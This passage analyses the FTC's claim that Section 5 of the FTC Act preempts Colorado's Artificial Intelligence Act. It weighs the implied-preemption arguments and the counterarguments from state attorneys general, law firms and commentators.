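Finally, the FTC claims that Section 5 can override state law. Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in May 2024, imposed broad duties on companies to avoid outputs that could have a disparate impact. The state repealed those rules in May 2026 and enacted a revised version. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the disputed rules were already gone when the FTC published its proposal. The FTC argues that the revised act raises similar concerns because an AI company might still be liable if its customers use a product in a discriminatory way, and might reduce that risk by altering its system's outputs without telling users. When it announced the proposal, the FTC (2026) went further, saying that Colorado's law "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives.

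The FTC admits that no part of the FTC Act expressly overrides state law. It relies on implied preemption, the rule that a federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. The law firm Reed Smith quotes the FTC's reasoning that a state law requiring a company "to deceive its consumers obviously conflicts" with Section 5. That reasoning is hard to dispute, but Colorado's law probably does not require anyone to deceive. The attorneys general add that only Congress or the courts can decide that a federal law overrides a state one. TechFreedom (2026) made a similar point in March, before the proposal appeared, noting that state consumer laws have long been valid unless they cannot be reconciled with the federal law.

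The FTC's own remedy also weakens its claim. Sayyed points out that a company could adjust its system to satisfy Colorado and tell users that it had done so. By the FTC's reasoning, an adequate disclosure changes what users expect, so nobody would be deceived and the company could obey both laws. The FTC could reply that a state law may be invalid if it obstructs the purpose of a federal one, even if a company can obey both. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might argue that the threat of liability in Colorado pushes developers to make changes that are difficult to disclose fully. A court would then need evidence of what developers changed because of the law and how much of it they could have explained to users.
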